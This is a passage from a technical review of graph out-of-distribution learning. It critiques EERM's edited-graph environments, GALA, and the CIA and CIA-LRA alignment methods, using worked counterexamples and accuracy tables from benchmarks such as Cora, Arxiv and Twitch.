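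These theorems concern the mean and variance of risk over real environments. They don't show that edited copies of one graph resemble the environments where someone will use the model.

The link between equal risks and invariance is also weaker than the theorems suggest. In the three-variable model, the rule with equal risks used the spurious variable. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a one-layer graph model in which the right weights are 1 on the stable feature and 0 on the spurious one. They state that only these weights minimise the variance of the risks, but always predicting zero also gives equal risks, because the environment affects only the spurious feature. The example also gives the network the correct depth for the stable feature, so the network doesn't have to learn that depth.

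### The original experiments

Wu and colleagues tested EERM against ERM on three kinds of change.

The first experiment added artificial spurious features to Cora and to Amazon-Photo, a network of products that people often buy together. One randomly initialised graph network generated labels from the original features, and another generated spurious features from the labels and an environment number. Of the ten resulting versions of each graph, one was used for training, one for validation and eight for testing. EERM consistently beat ERM on both datasets. Removing the spurious features at prediction time reduced accuracy on the training graph much more for ERM than for EERM, so EERM had relied on them less.

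The second kind of change was a move to a different network. On Twitch, they trained on German users, validated on one other network and tested on five more. EERM improved the ranking of users, measured by ROC-AUC, by up to 7.0%, and did better in most cases. They also used friendship networks from American universities, training on three at a time and testing on three others. EERM had the higher average accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. The largest gain was 3.6 points, from 50.2% to 53.8%. But this task has only two classes, every accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the standard deviation across runs reached 5.8 points.

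The university data already contained three real training graphs, but the experiment compared EERM only with ERM. Running V-REx with each graph as an environment would have shown whether the virtual environments added anything.

The third kind of change was change over time. On a series of Bitcoin transaction networks, EERM improved the F1 score for detecting illicit transactions by an average of 9.6% with one type of neural network and 10.0% with another. (F1 combines the share of illicit transactions found with the share of flagged transactions that are illicit.) Both methods did worse after a dark market shut down, which no model could have predicted from the training data.

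On Arxiv, they trained on papers published before 2011 and tested on three later periods. GraphSAGE and GPRGNN are two types of graph network.

| Network and method | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ERM | 42.1% | 39.9% | 36.7% |
| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.6% | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GPRGNN, ERM | 47.3% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| GPRGNN, EERM | 49.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% |

EERM does better in five of the six comparisons. These results are stronger evidence than those on the university networks because the gains with GPRGNN are several times the standard deviations. The change over time was also real, whereas the experimenters added the spurious features to Cora and Amazon-Photo.

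### What an edit can change

The main objection to EERM is that its copies of the graph differ only in their links. A spurious word in a paper's own text has the same relation to the label in every copy, so the penalty can act on it only through messages passed along the links. Real environments in which the word stops predicting the label are still scarce.

An edit can also damage the stable relation. Suppose a paper's label is the average of a stable feature X₁ over its four neighbours, plus noise. X₁ is independent across papers, and both X₁ and the noise have variance 1. One editor leaves the graph unchanged, and another replaces two of each paper's links with links to unrelated papers. The labels stay the same, so in the second copy half of the values averaged for each paper are unrelated to its label.

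| Weight on the neighbours' average of X₁ | Risk, original links | Risk, half the links replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true rule) | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| 0 (always predict zero) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The two risks differ by a quarter of the rule's weight on X₁, so they are equal only if the rule ignores X₁. With λ = 100, minimising average risk plus the variance penalty reduces that weight to about 0.10. A rule based on a spurious feature of the paper itself has the same risk in both copies, because no edit changes that feature. If the network can treat a node's own features separately from its neighbours', EERM will favour the spurious feature over the stable one.

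EERM limits this damage by limiting the number of edits. The damage may also be small when the neighbours matter less, as in Amazon-Photo, where Wu and colleagues note that neighbours' features add almost nothing to a node's own. But step 3 rewards the editors for the edits that change the risks most, which can be the ones that break the stable relation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also warn that modifying a graph may produce subgraphs that no longer have the same relation to the label. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes LiSA, which trains its generator to produce only subgraphs that preserve the label. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) generates new graphs for a given label instead of editing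 old ones, and reports better results than earlier methods on whole-graph tasks. Both methods still have to learn from the training data which patterns belong to the label. Edits are safer when someone knows from another source that they leave the label unchanged, for example when they imitate a website's random failure to record some friendships.

### How generated environments can reinforce a mistake

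*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general argument. It uses a graph version of the two-bit model, in which each example is a whole graph made by joining two small pieces. One piece corresponds to shape and the other to colour.

Some methods split each graph into an estimated stable piece and an estimated spurious piece. They generate new examples by joining the stable piece of one graph to the spurious piece of another and keeping the first graph's label. This works if the estimate is right. But if the network relies on colour, as ERM does in the two-bit model, it mistakes colour for the stable piece. The new examples then keep each colour with its label and attach a random shape. Colour still disagrees with the label 15% of the time, as in the original pool, but shape now disagrees with it 50% of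 the time.

If we treat the pool and the generated data as two environments, shape has an error rate of 25% in the pool and 50% in the generated data, while colour's is 15% in both. IRM would then drop shape and keep colour.

Chen and colleagues write that the argument extends to adversarial methods such as EERM, but they do not test EERM. The proof covers swapping pieces between graphs, so it doesn't apply directly to edits of single links, although the example with replaced links fails in a similar way.

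They then ask what would make learning possible without environment labels and propose two assumptions:

- *Variation sufficiency*: for every spurious piece, at least two of the hidden training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the stable piece's relation is the same in both.
- *Variation consistency*: the two pieces differ in how strongly they go with the label, and the same piece is the stronger one in every training environment.

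The second assumption excludes cases such as a stable piece that is wrong 20% of the time and a spurious piece that is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. In the pooled data both are wrong 20% of the time, so swapping them changes nothing.

Chen and colleagues say this also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. But the two processes described earlier both satisfy both assumptions, since colour is the stronger clue in every environment under either process, so choosing between them requires something beyond these assumptions.

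To make up for the missing environments, GALA trains an assistant model with ERM. It separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. GALA's theorem also requires, roughly, that the two groups differ in how the spurious piece relates to the label. This holds if the assistant follows a spurious colour, but not if colour is the stable feature. GALA therefore relies on the assistant's mistakes, much as EIIL relies on its reference model.

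GALA did well in the paper's experiments. The table shows test accuracy on artificial graphs with three classes. The column headings show how strongly each piece correlates with the label in training.

| Method | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Stable 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| GREA (generates environments) | 82.9% | 39.0% |
| MoleOOD (infers environments) | 49.9% | 34.8% |
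| GIL (infers environments) | 83.5% | 40.1% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 72.5% |

When the spurious piece was the stronger clue, methods that generate or infer environments were less accurate than ERM. On six datasets for predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets, GREA scored below ERM on all six, while GALA scored 0.8 to 3.8 points above it. All these tasks involve classifying whole graphs. Chen and colleagues say their results also apply to classifying nodes if each ego-graph counts as an example, but they report no node-level tests.

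Environment labels do not guarantee success on such data either. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Graphs via Hierarchical Semantic Environments*, Piao, Lee and colleagues (2024) took a dataset with nearly 7,000 recorded training environments and grouped its molecules by recorded environment, into two random groups, and into two inferred groups. All three groupings did about as well as ERM or worse. Piao and colleagues argue that treating thousands of environments as separate ignores the similarities between many of them, while two inferred groups are too coarse. Their method infers groups at several levels and improves on the best earlier method by at most 1.29% on one set of drug tasks and 2.83% on another.

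*A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (Sui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "stable-environmental features" for spurious features that never vary across the training environments. It also requires the extracted subgraphs of each class to have a similar overall structure across environments. This helps if the stable features share a structure that the spurious ones lack.

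### Aligning nodes of the same class

Wang and colleagues, who proved that IRM and V-REx can settle on the wrong depth, change the penalty instead of the environments. Their method, cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA), takes pairs of nodes with the same label but from different environments and adds the distance between their representations to the ordinary classification loss. For example, two papers on the same subject from different years should end up with similar representations, which discourages the network from encoding anything that changed between those years.

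This constrains the network more than V-REx does, because V-REx compares only one average loss per environment. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their causal model, CIA removes the spurious feature and finds the right depth if the network can represent that depth. They assume that, for each class, the stable pattern around a node is the same in every environment.

That assumption can fail. In the three-variable model, two examples with the same value of Y, one from each environment, have an expected squared difference of 15 in X₁ and 2 in X₂. Aligning such pairs would therefore favour X₂, the spurious variable.

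Too much alignment can also erase useful differences. On the four-class toy graph, a large penalty weight reduced CIA to random guessing after about 50 passes through the data. On the benchmark, with attention networks (GATs), CIA averaged 59.68% under covariate shift and 60.89% under concept shift, 1.9 and 1.3 points above ERM. Its average was also higher than those of IRM and V-REx under both shifts.

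CIA also allows a more direct test of virtual environments. Wang and colleagues replaced the V-REx penalty in EERM with CIA's penalty, which then acted on edited graphs instead of real environments. The table averages the results for covariate and concept shift.

| Dataset and division | ERM | EERM | EERM with CIA's penalty | CIA, real environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, degree | 58.3% | 47.3% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
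| Cora, word | 64.1% | 57.8% | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| CBAS | 69.9% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 71.9% |
| WebKB | 28.6% | 29.4% | 29.5% | 33.4% |

The better penalty recovers much of what EERM loses on the first three datasets, but still scores below ERM on them. The same penalty scores 2 to 7 points higher with real environments than with edited ones. The training procedures also differ in other ways, so the environments may not account for the whole gap.

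### Choosing pairs without environment labels

For graphs without environment labels, Wang and colleagues developed a second version, CIA-LRA (localized reweighting alignment), that picks its pairs by the label mix of their neighbourhoods. It aligns only nodes of the same class that lie within a few steps of each other, and gives each pair a weight proportional to

(difference in other-class neighbours) / (distance × difference in same-class neighbours).

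For example, suppose two biology papers are two steps apart. The first paper's neighbours are 60% biology and 40% chemistry, and the second's are 50% biology and 50% physics. Their shares of biology differ by 0.1, and their shares of the other subjects differ by 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the weight is 0.9/(2 × 0.1) = 4.5 before rescaling. If the second paper's neighbours were instead 20% biology and 80% chemistry, the weight would be 0.4/(2 × 0.4) = 0.5. CIA-LRA also trains a second network to reduce the influence of less useful links.

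Three assumptions take the place of the environment labels:

- Nearby nodes of the same class have similar stable features.
- Spurious features vary more than stable ones over short distances.
- Differences in the mix of other-class neighbours indicate differences in spurious features, while differences in the share of same-class neighbours indicate differences in stable ones.

Wang and colleagues support these with measurements on their datasets and derive an upper bound on the test error. The bound grows as training and test nodes differ more in their spurious features and in their neighbours from other classes. It assumes normally distributed features and a network that averages over neighbours once before classifying.

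The third assumption seems the least likely to hold. If biology papers that cite chemistry are a different kind of biology, aligning them with those that cite physics could remove a stable distinction.

With GATs, CIA-LRA averaged 61.94% accuracy under covariate shift and 63.03% under concept shift, 4.2 and 3.5 points above ERM. CIA-LRA uses no environment labels, yet it also did better than CIA. On Arxiv, by far the largest dataset, the gains over ERM were between 0.3 and 0.7 points. The 10-point gain on CBAS under covariate shift amounts to seven more correctly classified nodes out of 70.

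On Cora, the full method averaged 65.4% accuracy over the four splits, compared with 61.3% for V-REx. Removing the term for other-class neighbours lowered this to 63.2%, so that term helps. But giving more weight to pairs that differed in their same-class neighbours, contrary to the theory, still produced 62.7% accuracy, slightly above the 62.4% that CIA achieved with real environment labels. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from aligning nearby nodes or filtering links, whether or not the weights identify spurious features.

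### Comparing the methods on the same splits

EERM ran out of memory on the benchmark's Arxiv splits, where an editor that scores every pair of the 169,343 papers would need about 29 billion scores. The next table therefore leaves out Arxiv and averages GAT accuracy over the other four splits for each kind of shift. Mixup trains on blends of examples and their labels, and CaNet is a 2024 method that changes the network's architecture.

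| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 56.5% |
| EERM | 50.8% | 46.9% |
| CaNet | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| Mixup | 51.5% | 60.3% |
| CIA | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| CIA-LRA | 60.1% | 61.3% |

EERM scored below ERM on seven of the eight splits, in contrast to its original results. The original gains evidently don't carry over easily, but this doesn't show that they were wrong, because the two sets of experiments used different datasets, networks and tuning.

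Mixup beat CIA under concept shift without using environments. Much of its lead came from WebKB, where it reached 38.5%, compared with 31.8% for CIA-LRA. It fell below ERM under covariate shift, so its results under one kind of shift are not a good guide to its results under the other.

CIA-LRA leads in both columns, but its developers ran this comparison themselves in 2024. The comparison does not include later node-level methods, such as the structure-aware framework by Yuan, Tang and Zhang (2025), cited in *Spiking Graph Predictive Coding for Reliable OOD Generalization* (2026).
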